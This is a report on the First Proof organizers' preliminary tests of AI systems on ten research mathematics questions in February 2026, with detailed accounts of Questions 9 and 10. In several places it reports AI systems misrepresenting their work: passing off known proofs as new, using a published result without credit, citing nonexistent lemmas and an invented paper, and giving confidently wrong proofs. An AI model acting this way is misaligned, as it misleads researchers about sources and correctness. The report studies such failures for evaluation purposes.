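# The First Proof organizers' preliminary tests of AI systems on research mathematics (February 2026)

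## What is First Proof, and why did its organizers test AI systems first?

First Proof is a project to measure how well AI systems can prove new mathematical statements without human help. It went public on 5 February 2026, when eleven mathematicians (the organizers) posted ten questions from their own unpublished research. They also posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, so anyone had about a week to try the questions on an AI system before the answers came out.

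The organizers had first tested the questions themselves, chiefly on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, then the strongest public systems from OpenAI and Google. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, reported that the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions" in one shot, meaning that the system gets the question once and answers without hints, corrections or follow-up. The organizers expected that some back-and-forth would produce better answers, but they left it out to keep the protocol clear. AI systems have improved a good deal since. In October 2026, the best system in the project's third round solved nine of ten new questions, according to First Proof (2026).

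The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage when the whole batch of dough ferments before the baker divides it into loaves. The organizers meant the ten questions as a similar early stage, a trial to learn how to build a benchmark (a standard test with fixed rules and scoring). They set no rules for how the public should use this first batch of questions, and they did not grade what people sent in.

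### The organizers and their aims

The best-known organizer is Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014. Ten of the eleven organizers contributed one question each, and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin did not contribute one. Most work at universities, though Tamara Kolda runs a consultancy, MathSci.ai.

The organizers were partly motivated by a desire for independence from AI companies, which sometimes pay mathematicians around US$5,000 per problem to write test questions. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford turned down one such invitation in April 2025. "I thought there should be a broader, independent and public effort," he told the New York Times in an interview that The Star also ran, as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*. The organizers held their founding meeting in early December 2025 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley,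 which hosted them with money from its director's fund. They took no other funding for the design or running of the project, and none of them worked for or consulted with an AI company while it lasted. This account covers only the first batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) discloses that by June 2026 the project had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

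They also worried about hype. A high school student had written to Hairer wondering whether machines would soon make mathematicians useless, and the organizers feared that talk of AI "solving" mathematics would scare off students and research funders. They still considered it settled that mathematicians could already use commercial systems to search the literature, check manuscripts for errors, write code and discuss ideas. They wanted to know how the systems performed without an expert's help.

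### What earlier tests left out

Most mathematics tests for AI at the time used contest problems. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. The organizers argued that contest problems are an artificial domain because they bear little resemblance to a researcher's work.

In the months before February 2026, AI had also solved several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. But Howlett (2026) pointed out in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that these were not controlled experiments. AI systems tend to present forgotten proofs from the literature as new, and one recent result from the start-up Axiom Math had turned out to be such a proof. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the organizers, also complained that people at the companies that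 make the systems write almost all the papers about using them, which came across to him as "a bit of an advertisement".

Three existing benchmarks came closer to research. This is how they stood in early 2026:

- FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished, expert-level problems, nearly all of them private, and each has a whole number or a formula as its answer so that a program can mark it.
- RealMath takes its questions from papers that appeared after a system's training data ends, and it too relies on short answers that a program can mark.
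- IMProofBench does require research-level proofs, which human experts check, but its questions are private.

Short answers are easy to mark, but a correct number can come from a bad argument, and the argument is what research produces. When questions are private, outsiders cannot judge how hard or how natural they are. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also has access to some of its problems and solutions. First Proof instead made its questions public, so everyone can read them, but nobody can use them again as a clean test.

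Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who was not involved in the project, called First Proof "a much better experiment than any I have seen to date".

### Proofs, lemmas and contamination

A proof is an argument that shows a statement is true in every case the statement covers, with each step following from definitions, known results or earlier steps. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. Most of the ten questions come from lemmas.

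Spielman's question is a fair example of these. It concerns a graph, which is a set V of points (vertices) with edges joining some pairs of them. If every vertex is given a number, one can square the difference between the numbers at the two ends of each edge and add up the squares. Spielman calls a set S of vertices "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers, the edges with both ends in S contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. A single vertex is always ε-light because it contains no edges. The question is whether large light sets always exist, meaning whether there is one constant c > 0 such that every graph, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light set of at least cε|V| vertices.

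If every vertex is connected to every other, finding such a set is easy, because any set of up to ε|V| vertices will do. Irregular graphs are harder. Checking a million of them by computer would not settle the claim, because it covers all graphs. Spielman's proof builds the set one vertex at a time and shows that c = 1/42 works. He found the proof while writing a 2015 paper on solving large systems of linear equations, but left it out because the main results did not depend on it.

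Abouzaid and colleagues say that many of the ten questions are too minor to publish alone and will become parts of larger papers. The set is less representative than they suggest when they call it a sample from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are working on now. One question is about a decade old, and the organizers filtered all of them to suit AI systems. Each answer had to fit in roughly five pages, because companies cap the length of a response and quality drops in long ones. The organizers also avoided questions that need pictures, which AI systems handled badly. Abouzaid said they would have used a picture if they had wanted to trip the systems up.

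Grading the answers takes the most work. Eight of the ten questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about four of those right, and graders have to judge the proofs. They can't simply compare a proof with the question author's own, because a correct statement may have several quite different proofs and a false one several counterexamples. Someone who knows the field has to read the argument and check each step. The organizers had no formal grading scheme in February, which was one of their two reasons for not calling the set a benchmark. The other was that ten questions are too few. More would have been hard to get, since they estimated that a typical mathematician comes up with and settles only a few suitable questions a year.

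Contamination is the presence of an answer, or much of one, in the material a system was trained on or can find online. It ruins a test of reasoning because a system that has found the proof looks the same as one that has worked it out. The organizers wanted to let systems search the web, as working mathematicians do, so they needed questions whose answers were not there. They said the answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any public forum. There was at least one partial exception, a very short sketch of the proof for Hairer's question that had been on his homepage for some time.

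### The part of research that First Proof covers

Proving a stated claim is only the last part of mathematical research. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organizer, compares research in mathematics to experimental science, where researchers have to come up with a big question and design an experiment before running it. In mathematics, the design stage means building a framework that breaks the big question into smaller ones. First Proof tests AI systems only on the last stage, answering the smaller questions.

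The organizers illustrate what this leaves out with the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman could prove it only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for them. No question in First Proof calls for work like Thurston's or Hamilton's. The organizers picked the proving stage because it is the easiest to measure, but they also considered tests of the other stages essential. Four months later, Abouzaid and colleagues still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

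### Timeline

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Early December 2025 | The organizers meet at the Simons Institute. |
| A few weeks before the release | Screening: they try roughly 20 candidate questions on public AI systems and keep ten. |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Final runs: they put the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think with two fixed prompts. |
| 5 February 2026 | They post the ten questions and encrypt the answers. |
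| 13 February 2026 | They release the human solutions. |
| 14 March 2026 | They announce a second batch, which they will run as a formal benchmark. |
| March 2026 | They revise the paper on the preprint server arXiv, adding the human solutions and each author's comments on the best AI answers. |

### The ten questions

The wording below is much looser than the original, and a system that answered only these versions would not have answered the question.

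| No. | Author | Field | The question in plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial) | Stochastic analysis | Add a fixed smooth function to every random field from the Φ⁴₃ measure, a model in quantum field theory. Do the old and new measures agree on which events have probability zero? |
| 2 | Paul Nelson (Aarhus) | Representation theory | Given a representation of the matrix group GL(n+1), does it contain one function that works for all suitable representations of GL(n) at once, in the sense that a certain integral is finite and never zero? |
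| 3 | Lauren Williams (Harvard) | Algebraic combinatorics | Is there a random process on the rearrangements of a list of numbers whose long-run probabilities equal certain ratios of polynomials, and whose rules do not use those polynomials? |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley) | Polynomial inequalities | Combine two polynomials p and q, whose roots are all real, by a set formula. If Φ measures how tightly roots crowd together, is 1/Φ of the combination at least 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)? |
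| 5 | Andrew Blumberg (Columbia) | Algebraic topology | Define a version of the "slice filtration", which sorts objects with symmetry by a kind of connectivity, and prove a test for where an object falls in it. |
| 6 | Daniel Spielman (Yale) | Spectral graph theory | Does every graph have a large ε-light set of vertices? |
| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger (Chicago) | Lattices in Lie groups | Can a uniform lattice (a kind of discrete symmetry group) with an element of order 2 be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover looks like a point to rational homology? |
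| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid (Stanford) | Symplectic geometry | Take a surface in four-dimensional space with flat faces, four at each vertex, that all satisfy the "Lagrangian" condition. Can one always smooth it and keep that condition? |
| 9 | Joe Kileel (Texas at Austin) | Tensor analysis | Rescale each member of a family of number arrays built from determinants. Do polynomial equations of fixed degree detect exactly when the scaling factors split into a product of four simpler ones? |
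| 10 | Tamara Kolda (MathSci.ai) | Numerical linear algebra | Explain how to solve quickly a linear system that comes up in fitting a data array with missing entries, without any computation as large as the full array. |

Only questions 5 and 10 don't have a yes-or-no answer. Question 10 is the most open-ended because it calls for a method and an account of how much computation it takes, while the others call for a theorem.

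### Why test before the release?

The organizers tested AI systems first to find out which candidate questions were usable. A question was unusable if a system found an existing answer that the author had not known about, or if a system could not understand the one-page statement. To check for understanding, the organizers looked at whether the system could restate the question in its own terms before it began. Trial runs also let authors fix their questions. Kolda's early results disappointed her because the AI seemed confused about the problem and ignored key information, so she rewrote the statement with more explicit instructions.

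They also wanted to find the boundary between questions the systems could and couldn't solve, and they give this as their reason for trying about twice as many questions as they needed. Their paper presents only the ten they kept, so outsiders can't tell which of the others the systems could solve.

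## How were the preliminary tests run?

The organizers tested in two stages. They first screened roughly 20 candidate questions, then did the final runs on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on 4 and 5 February 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues describe both stages very briefly, so the other details come from the authors' comments on the AI answers and from interviews.

### The screening

The organizers began with Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, and GPT-5.1 Pro. They added its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, when it became available. Their paper doesn't give the prompts from this stage or say whether every candidate question went to every system.

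They kept a question only if it met four conditions:

1. The AI system had not turned up an existing answer that the authors did not know about. This removed questions that someone had already settled.
2. A one-page statement was enough for the system to restate the question in its own terms. This removed questions that need a long build-up of definitions.
3. The question's authors agreed to release a human proof of the right length by the deadline. This removed questions with long proofs, and any that a co-author wanted to hold back. Hairer, for instance, wrote his solution with Jacopo Peroni, and Blumberg's question came out of work with Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson.
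4. No organizer contributed more than one question. This removed surplus candidates from the same person, and it also helped to spread the set across fields.

None of these conditions selects for difficulty, since none depends on whether a system solved the question. But the organizers knew how the systems had done when they chose, and it would be a coincidence if the first three conditions and the one-per-person rule had cut 20 candidates to exactly ten. The paper doesn't say how many candidates failed each condition, so the organizers may also have used their own judgment.

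The literature check was limited because it relied on the AI system to reveal what it had found, and a system can use a published result without naming it. This happened with Kolda's question, and she found the source herself with a web search. The check also covered only answers that the authors had not known about, so it did not exclude Hairer's question, for which he had posted a proof sketch. It did not exclude questions closely related to published theorems either. Kileel's question is a fourth-order variant of a theorem he published with two co-authors in 2024, and he writes that a system that found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start". For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues also checked whether a closely related proof in the literature would answer the question.

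The comprehension check was also limited because a system can restate a question correctly and still misunderstand it later. Kileel reports that some wrong answers to his question "seemed to get confused about the question setup midway through".

The paper omits some early failures. In an interview reprinted by The Star, Williams described a test in which the model announced a final solution, noticed a catch and changed its answer, in an endless loop. Her written comments on Question 3 are mainly about the best answers, so they understandably don't mention this.

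### The final runs and their two prompts

The two prompts share most of their text. In both, the organizers told the system that it was about to see a research-level mathematics question and that the question had an answer. They asked for its best effort at a complete answer that met the standards of rigor and scholarship in the mathematical literature. The output had to be a working document in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for their papers.

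They differ on two points:

| | First prompt | No-internet prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | Does not mention it, so the system may search | Tells the system not to search and to reason its way to the answer |
| Whether the answer is online | Warns that the answer might not appear on the internet | Does not mention it |

The organizers labelled the no-internet prompt "Internet Discouraged". That name is more accurate, because the prompt was only an instruction and the paper doesn't say that anyone switched off the search tool. Even without searching, the system could draw on what it had learned from papers in training.

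The prompts differ in two ways, so a difference in their results could not be attributed to web search alone. The warning in the first prompt might also matter, since it could lead a system to stop searching early or to distrust an answer it found. The organizers did not test the two changes separately, and ten questions would have been too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Both prompts also gave the systems a little help by revealing that someone had already settled each question. A mathematician stuck on a lemma can't be sure that anyone will ever settle it. The prompts did not reveal the answers to yes-or-no questions.

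The request for scholarship set a standard for judging the answers. A proof that relies on an unpublished sketch or uses a known technique without credit falls short of it, even if the mathematics is right. Hairer applied this standard to Question 1, objecting that GPT-Pro quoted his short note as if it contained a detailed proof, although the prompt had asked for publication standards.

If every question went to both systems with both prompts, the final runs produced four answers per question and 40 in all. The paper doesn't confirm this number or give the settings or how long each system took. The first version of the paper did not include the prompts, so people who tried the questions on their own systems during the first week could not copy the set-up from it. The organizers added the prompts in an appendix in March 2026, about a month after they released the solutions.

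### Who judged the answers?

Each question's author judged the answers to it and then wrote a short comment on the best ones. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* that they hope the discussion will help readers who know the relevant field to assess such answers.

A question's author is well placed to check the answers, because finding an error in a fluent proof takes time. Hairer told the Times that the systems "display absolute confidence", and that he found it intellectually painful to work out whether they were right. Abouzaid knew Question 8 well enough to tell that the two best answers must contain a gap before he had found it, because neither discussed whether certain choices made near the corners and edges of the surface were compatible. In his comment on the question, he said he located the wrong step in one of them only "after a careful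 reading".

Several comments identify the exact step that fails, so another expert can check the criticism without relying on the author's word. Weinberger, for example, gives a counterexample to a statement that appears in answers to both prompts. Other judgments rest more on one reader's impression. Srivastava writes that a sequence of steps in an answer to Question 4 "did not make sense to me". Spielman thinks it unlikely that anyone could turn Gemini's approach to Question 6 into a correct proof, but he doesn't show that it is impossible.

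The review was not blind. The authors knew they were reading AI answers, and their comments often name the system. The paper doesn't mention a second referee for any answer. The organizers also had no grading scale, which makes some of their wording hard to compare. Kileel calls the best answer to Question 9 "essentially correct". Blumberg uses the same phrase for the definition and theorem in the best answers to Question 5, but he found parts of their proofs sketchy or slightly garbled. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, counts Question 9 as a success and Question 5 as a failure. That reading is reasonable, but with a scale, the organizers would have decided in advance how much garbling a correct proof may contain. The second batch had a four-grade scale, and at least two referees read each anonymized answer.

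The organizers did not publish a score for each run in the paper either. The comments often leave out which system or which prompt produced the answer under discussion:

| Question | Does the comment name the system behind the best answer? | Does it name the prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Hairer) | Yes, as "GPT-Pro" | No |
| 2 (Nelson) | Yes | No |
| 3 (Williams) | No | No |
| 4 (Srivastava) | Yes | Yes |
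| 5 (Blumberg) | Yes, both systems | No |
| 6 (Spielman) | Yes, both systems | No |
| 7 (Weinberger) | No | Yes, both prompts |
| 8 (Abouzaid) | No | Yes, both prompts |
| 9 (Kileel) | No | Yes |
| 10 (Kolda) | No | No |

Only Srivastava's comment gives both the system and the prompt. Kileel identifies the best answer to Question 9 by the label "NoInternet-040226". The label appears to combine the prompt with the date, 4 February 2026, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from OpenAI's system or Google's. The comments alone aren't enough to determine which system did better or whether web search helped.

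The paper describes a single "best LLM solution" to Question 10, while Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both systems solved it. She also gives the total number of questions solved, two out of ten, which the paper does not state.

Reporting the best answers makes the systems look better than a strict one-shot test would. Suppose a system has a 30 percent chance of proving a statement on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of four answers is correct is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Real answers from the same system are not independent, so the advantage would be smaller. A reader who knows only that the best answer was correct still doesn't know how often to expect a correct one.

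### Privacy and possible leaks

Testing the questions on commercial systems revealed them to the companies before the release. The organizers switched off the option that lets a company use chats to train and improve its models, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. As the organizers read the terms of service, OpenAI may keep a chat longer once it has removed the link to the user, and Google may keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer has looked at it.

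The stored chats would have contained the questions and the systems' attempts at them. The organizers say they tried to keep their own answers private throughout, so the most likely leak was that someone at a company could see a question early, perhaps with a partly correct AI proof. On the day the questions came out, OpenAI could still have held any screening chat from after about 6 January under the 30-day rule.

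Such a leak would hardly have affected the organizers' own results. For a screening chat to help in the final runs, a company would have had to train a model on it, against the user's setting, and deploy that model within weeks. A leak would matter more for the companies' own attempts in the week after the release, since seeing the questions early would have given their staff extra time. There is no evidence that anyone used the chats, but for the second batch the organizers screened questions only through services that keep no data. This ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms.

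### Discrepancies in the record

The paper says the organizers chose not to "even re-run the queries", but the comments suggest quite a few runs. Nelson mentions what happened "in some attempts", Williams describes a "common response", and Blumberg writes that "a number of LLM runs" cited nonexistent lemmas or, in one case, an invented paper.

The two accounts are consistent if re-running means sending the same prompt to the same system twice, though the organizers never say explicitly that it does. Two systems and two prompts give four answers to a question without any repeat, and the screening would have added more from up to three systems. Kolda's second try would not break the rule either, because it used a rewritten question. If this reading is right, some of the comments also draw on the screening, although the appendix that contains them mentions only the runs of 4 and 5 February.

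A second discrepancy is that some of the final runs are dated 5 February, but the organizers submitted the first version of the paper to arXiv at 01:37 UTC that day, when it was still 4 February in the United States, where nine of the eleven organizers work. Their verdict that the systems struggled therefore can't rest on all the final runs, unless those dated 5 February took place in Europe in the first hours after midnight.

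Other evidence also suggests that the organizers reached their verdict before testing was complete. In the paper, they say they had run preliminary tests on "many of our ten questions", which implies that they had not yet tested all ten on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Times interview includes the verdict, but Kolda is still waiting in it to see how her revised question does in "the final results". The verdict probably rested on the screening and whatever final runs had finished by then, which affects how much the published comments support it.

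The organizers' documents are also inconsistent about which systems they used to choose the questions. The first paper lists Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro for the screening. The report on the second batch includes a table comparing the two batches, which lists GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think under problem selection for the first batch. Either Deep Think was also used in the screening and the first paper omits it, or the later table merges the two stages.

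They are also inconsistent about web access. The paper's introduction says that the systems had "unfettered access" to resources such as internet searches. The organizers left that sentence in the March version, although that version's appendix includes the no-internet prompt. heise online's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?*, published before the solutions came out, names the right two systems but mentions only unrestricted search. Its reporters could not have learned about the no-internet prompt from the first version of the paper.

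Some accounts name the wrong systems. The fsnews365 blog post *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve Real Mathematical Research Problems?* (2026) lists GPT-5.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro among the systems that got one chance at the ten questions. Both were used in the screening, and GPT-5.1 Pro was already out of date by the final runs. Kolda's essay names "Gemini Deep Research", a different Google product from the Deep Think named in the paper. Howlett doesn't confuse the systems, but he reports that AIs produced confident proofs for every problem. Not every system did, since ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer Question 6.

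## Which questions did the AI systems answer correctly?

The AI systems answered two of the ten questions correctly, Question 9 by Joe Kileel and Question 10 by Tamara Kolda. Question 9 is a yes-or-no question about arrays of determinants. The best answer used the same equations as Kileel's solution but proved the harder half differently. Question 10 is about solving a large linear system quickly, and the best answer was better than Kolda's own. Both questions had a close precedent in the literature.

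### Question 9: determinants with unknown scales

Given n matrices, each with three rows and four columns, where n is at least 5, we can choose four, with repeats allowed, and stack one row from each into a 4 × 4 square. The determinant of the square is a number that is zero exactly when one row is a weighted sum of the others. Each matrix has three rows, so every choice of four matrices gives 3⁴ = 81 determinants, which form a 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 array, called a tensor. There are n⁴ of these tensors, one for each ordered choice (a, b, c, d) of four matrices.

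Now suppose someone multiplies each tensor by its own number λ(a, b, c, d) and reveals only the results. Kileel asked whether polynomial equations can detect when these factors split into a product of four simpler ones, so that

λ(a, b, c, d) = u(a) · v(b) · w(c) · x(d).

The equations must not depend on the original matrices, and their degree must not grow with n. They only have to work for generic matrices, meaning all but a negligible set of special cases. The problem excludes the choices with a = b = c = d, where λ is zero.

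The question comes from computer vision, though Kileel left that out of the statement. A 3 × 4 matrix can describe a camera's position, orientation and calibration. The 81 determinants for four cameras make up their "quadrifocal tensor", which relates the positions of one point in four photographs. Miao, Lerman and Kileel (2026) use these tensors in *QuadSync* to work out where all n cameras were. Photographs determine each tensor only up to an unknown scale factor, so the method has to find suitable factors first. The result behind Question 9 guarantees that equations of the kind Kileel asked for are enough to find them. Factors that split are harmless because they are equivalent to rescaling the cameras' matrices.

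### Why the equations exist

In his solution, Kileel first combines all n⁴ tensors into one large tensor with 3n positions in each of its four directions. For n = 5, this is a 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 array of 50,625 numbers. He then flattens it into a matrix. Each of the matrix's 3n rows corresponds to one choice for the top row of the 4 × 4 square, and each of its 27n³ columns corresponds to one choice for the other three rows. For n = 5, the matrix has 15 rows and 3,375 columns.

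The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. A random 15 × 3,375 matrix almost always has rank 15, but this one has rank at most 4. To see why, fix the lower three rows of the square and let the top row be (t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄). Expanding the determinant along the top row gives

t₁C₁ + t₂C₂ + t₃C₃ + t₄C₄,

where the four numbers C₁ to C₄ depend only on the lower rows. Every column of the flattening is therefore a weighted sum of the same four columns, the ones that list t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ for all 3n possible top rows. Adding more matrices makes these four columns longer, but there are still only four of them.

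A minor is the determinant of a square block formed by picking some rows and columns of a matrix. A matrix has rank at most 4 exactly when all its 5 × 5 minors are zero. Each of these minors is a polynomial of degree 5 in the entries, whatever n is, and writing it down does not require the original matrices. The large tensor has four flattenings, one for each direction, and Kileel's equations set all their 5 × 5 minors to zero.

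He still had to prove that the equations hold for the rescaled tensors exactly when λ splits. One direction is easy, because if λ splits, the rescaling multiplies each row and column of a flattening by a nonzero number, which leaves the rank unchanged. The zeros at a = b = c = d make no difference, because those tensors were already zero. Any four rows taken from a three-row matrix must include a repeat.

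For the other direction, Kileel assumes that all the minors vanish and works out what λ must be. He first rescales so that λ = 1 whenever exactly three of the four indices are 1. Then he picks particular 5 × 5 blocks whose determinants are simple enough to analyse. The first kind has a determinant of the form

s · λ(a, 1, b, 1) · [λ(a, 1, b, 1) − λ(a, a, 1, 1)],

where s depends only on the matrices. The determinant is zero by assumption and λ(a, 1, b, 1) is not, so the two λ's must be equal as long as s is not zero. Since s is a polynomial in the entries of the matrices, one example in which it is nonzero proves that it is nonzero for generic matrices. Kileel found such an example by computer, using random numbers.

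Two more rounds of the same kind determine the rest. For a single number c, λ equals c when two of the indices are 1, c² when one is, and c³ when none is. This pattern splits because one can set u, v and w equal to 1 for the first matrix and c for all others, and x equal to 1/c for the first matrix and 1 for all others. For example, if none of the indices is 1, the product is c · c · c · 1 = c³.

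### The AI proof

The best AI answer, from a run with the no-internet prompt, contained the same equations as Kileel's solution, the 5 × 5 minors of the four flattenings. Kileel writes in the paper by Abouzaid and colleagues that the AI's proof differs from his.

The AI proof uses geometry where he calculates with selected minors. The columns of a flattening span a four-dimensional subspace of a 3n-dimensional space, and the Grassmannian is the space whose points are all such subspaces. The 3n coordinates come in n blocks of three, one for each matrix. Multiplying each block by its own nonzero number rescales the coordinates, and these rescalings form a group called a torus. The rescalings that leave a given subspace in place make up its stabilizer. Multiplying every block by the same number always leaves the subspace in place. For a generic subspace no other rescaling does, so the stabilizer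 is one-dimensional.

Kileel gives only an outline of how the AI proof gets from there to the splitting of λ, but an argument of this type can go as follows:

1. Fix the last three indices b, c and d. Unless all three are the same, the corresponding columns of the original flattening already span the whole four-dimensional subspace.
2. Multiplying by λ rescales block a of these columns by λ(a, b, c, d), which moves the subspace.
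3. A different choice b′, c′, d′ moves the same subspace by the factors λ(a, b′, c′, d′). If the rescaled flattening still has rank 4, both choices must move it to the same place.
4. The ratio of the two rescalings therefore lies in the stabilizer, so it is the same number for every a. This means that the dependence of λ on a separates out as a factor u(a).
5. The other three flattenings give v, w and x in the same way.

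The case b = c = d needs a separate argument, because the columns then span only a line. Kileel found this part of the AI proof "somewhat fidgety", but he did not report an error in it.

Other runs gave the wrong answer, that no equations with the required properties exist. Kileel doesn't say how many runs of each kind there were.

### The theorem from 2024

The closest precedent for Question 9 is Kileel's earlier theorem with Miao and Lerman, which is about groups of three cameras instead of four. It appears in their 2024 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Tensor-Based Synchronization and the Low-Rankness of the Block Trifocal Tensor*. Three cameras give a 3 × 3 × 3 "trifocal" tensor, whose entries are also 4 × 4 determinants, with two rows from the first camera and one from each of the others.

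| | 2024 theorem | Question 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrices in each group | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest n | 4 | 5 |
| Large tensor | 3n × 3n × 3n | 3n × 3n × 3n × 3n |
| Ranks of the flattenings | 6, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Conclusion if the rescaled tensor has the same ranks | λ splits into three factors | λ splits into four factors |

The 6 in the table comes from the camera that supplies two rows, because two rows of four entries have six 2 × 2 determinants. With four cameras, each supplies one row, so all the ranks are 4 and the statement is simpler. The proofs are similar too, since the 2024 paper also picks out blocks of the flattenings whose determinants must be zero and uses them to solve for λ.

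Someone who knew this theorem would know which equations to try for Question 9 and could quickly adapt the easy half of the proof. The harder half would take more work because the choice of minors has to change. The AI proof did not follow the 2024 paper's method for this half, which is evidence that the system did not simply adapt the paper line by line. It may still have got the equations from the paper, which had been online since September 2024 and could have been in the system's training data.

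Because the question didn't mention cameras, the system would have had to recognize the determinants as camera tensors before it could use the theorem. That link was in the literature too, since Oeding (2015) had described the quadrifocal tensor, in almost the same words as Question 9, as 81 special 4 × 4 minors of a matrix made by stacking the cameras.

### Question 10: fitting an array with missing entries

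Question 10 is about finding patterns in an incomplete array of data. For example, measuring the levels of many proteins in many patients over time produces a three-way array (patient, protein, time), but if patients come in on different days, most entries will be missing. *Tensor Decomposition with Unaligned Observations* (Tang, Kolda and Zhang, 2024) introduced a way to analyse such data, and Question 10 grew out of later work on the same problem. *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions Exploiting Kronecker Structure* (Brust and Kolda, 2026) lists spectroscopy and simulations on irregular grids as other sources of such data.

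A CP decomposition approximates each entry of the array by a sum of r products. In the example, each product has one factor for the patient, one for the protein and one for the time. The usual way to find the factors is to hold all but one set fixed, solve for that set, and then move on to the next. In Question 10, the set to solve for belongs to a continuous quantity such as time, so its factors should form smooth curves. To make them smooth, one writes the table of time factors as KW. Here K is a known n × n matrix that describes how strongly the values at any two time points should be related, and W is an unknown n × r matrix. The equation for W is

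[(Z ⊗ K)ᵀSSᵀ(Z ⊗ K) + λ(I ⊗ K)] vec(W) = (I ⊗ K) vec(B).

The matrix Z contains the products of the factors that are held fixed. The Kronecker product Z ⊗ K replaces each entry of Z with that entry times K. S selects the q known entries of the array, vec(W) lists the entries of W in one column, and B combines the data with Z. The number λ, unrelated to the λ in Question 9, controls how smooth the curves must be. The matrix F = Sᵀ(Z ⊗ K) has one row for each known entry, and multiplying it by vec(W) gives the model's predictions for those entries.

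A standard solver eliminates the nr unknowns one at a time, and each elimination can change up to (nr)² coefficients, so the total work is on the order of n³r³. Building the matrix also requires computing FᵀF, which takes about another qn²r² operations.

The conjugate gradient method avoids both problems. It starts from a guess and improves it in rounds, each of which only requires multiplying the matrix by one vector. A program can do that without constructing the matrix. A preconditioner, which is a rough approximation to the matrix that is easy to invert, reduces the number of rounds.

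In her question, Kolda told the AI systems to use preconditioned conjugate gradients and to avoid any computation as large as the full array. They had to supply a fast way to do the multiplication, a preconditioner and an analysis of how much computation the method needs. This is real work, but narrower than finding a method from scratch.

### A worked example

An array of size 100 × 2,000 × 5,000, with time as the first direction (so n = 100), has a billion entries, of which we assume q = 100,000 are known. With r = 10 there are 1,000 unknowns, and a standard solver needs about 1,000³ = 1 billion operations. Forming the matrix takes 100 times as many, 100,000 × 100² × 10² = 100 billion.

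Kolda's solution, written with Johannes Brust, splits the multiplication by FᵀF into two steps. The first computes the model's predictions for all the known entries, and the second combines them back into a table the size of W. Each step takes about qnr = 100 million operations. The preconditioner uses only the diagonal of the matrix, which is quick to compute. The solution also rewrites the system using the eigenvectors of K, which may reduce the number of rounds.

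The AI systems found a faster way to multiply. The model predicts the value for one patient and one protein at one time using the row of KW for that time. Kolda's procedure computes this row separately for every known entry. With 100,000 known entries and only 100 time points, it computes each row about 1,000 times on average. It is much quicker to compute KW once, which takes n²r = 100,000 operations, and then look up the row for each known entry. Combining that row with the fixed factors takes r operations per entry, or qr = 1 million in all. The total is 1.1 million operations instead of 100 million. Adding together the contributions that share a time point, then multiplying by K once, speeds up the second step in the same way.

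Kolda didn't state in her comment how much computation the AI method needs. The last column below follows from the technique she identified as the method's main idea and assumes the preconditioner uses the same shortcut. The other columns use the formulas in her solution. All the columns ignore constant factors and assume p = 50 rounds.

| Step | Standard solver | Kolda's method | With the faster multiplication |
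| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form the matrix | qn²r² = 100 billion | not needed | not needed |
| Build the preconditioner | not needed | qn² + qr² ≈ 1 billion | n²r + qr ≈ 1 million |
| Solve | n³r³ = 1 billion | pqnr = 5 billion | p(n²r + qr) = 55 million |
| Total | 101 billion | about 6 billion | about 56 million |

Kolda's method is about 17 times as fast as the standard solver in this example, and the faster multiplication speeds it up by roughly another factor of 100. She doesn't specify the number of rounds, but she expects it to be modest. By her formulas, her method would be as slow as the standard solver only at about 1,000 rounds.

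Two of the operation counts in her solution don't match their formulas. Her Lemma 1 gives the count for computing the predictions as q(n + r), or 11 million here, but its formula involves multiplying a q × n matrix by an n × r matrix, which ordinarily takes qnr operations, or 100 million. This error doesn't affect her totals, because they use qnr. Her count for the preconditioner is too high, because its formula also takes only about qnr operations. Correcting it would lower her total from about 6 billion to about 5 billion.

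### Where the faster method came from

Kolda judged the best AI answer correct and "better than the solution I provided", because it required less computation. It did not rewrite the system with eigenvectors, as hers did, but she did not consider that necessary. The faster multiplication would also work with the rewritten system. She wrote that the AI answer had an insight that was "obvious in hindsight" but that she had not seen herself.

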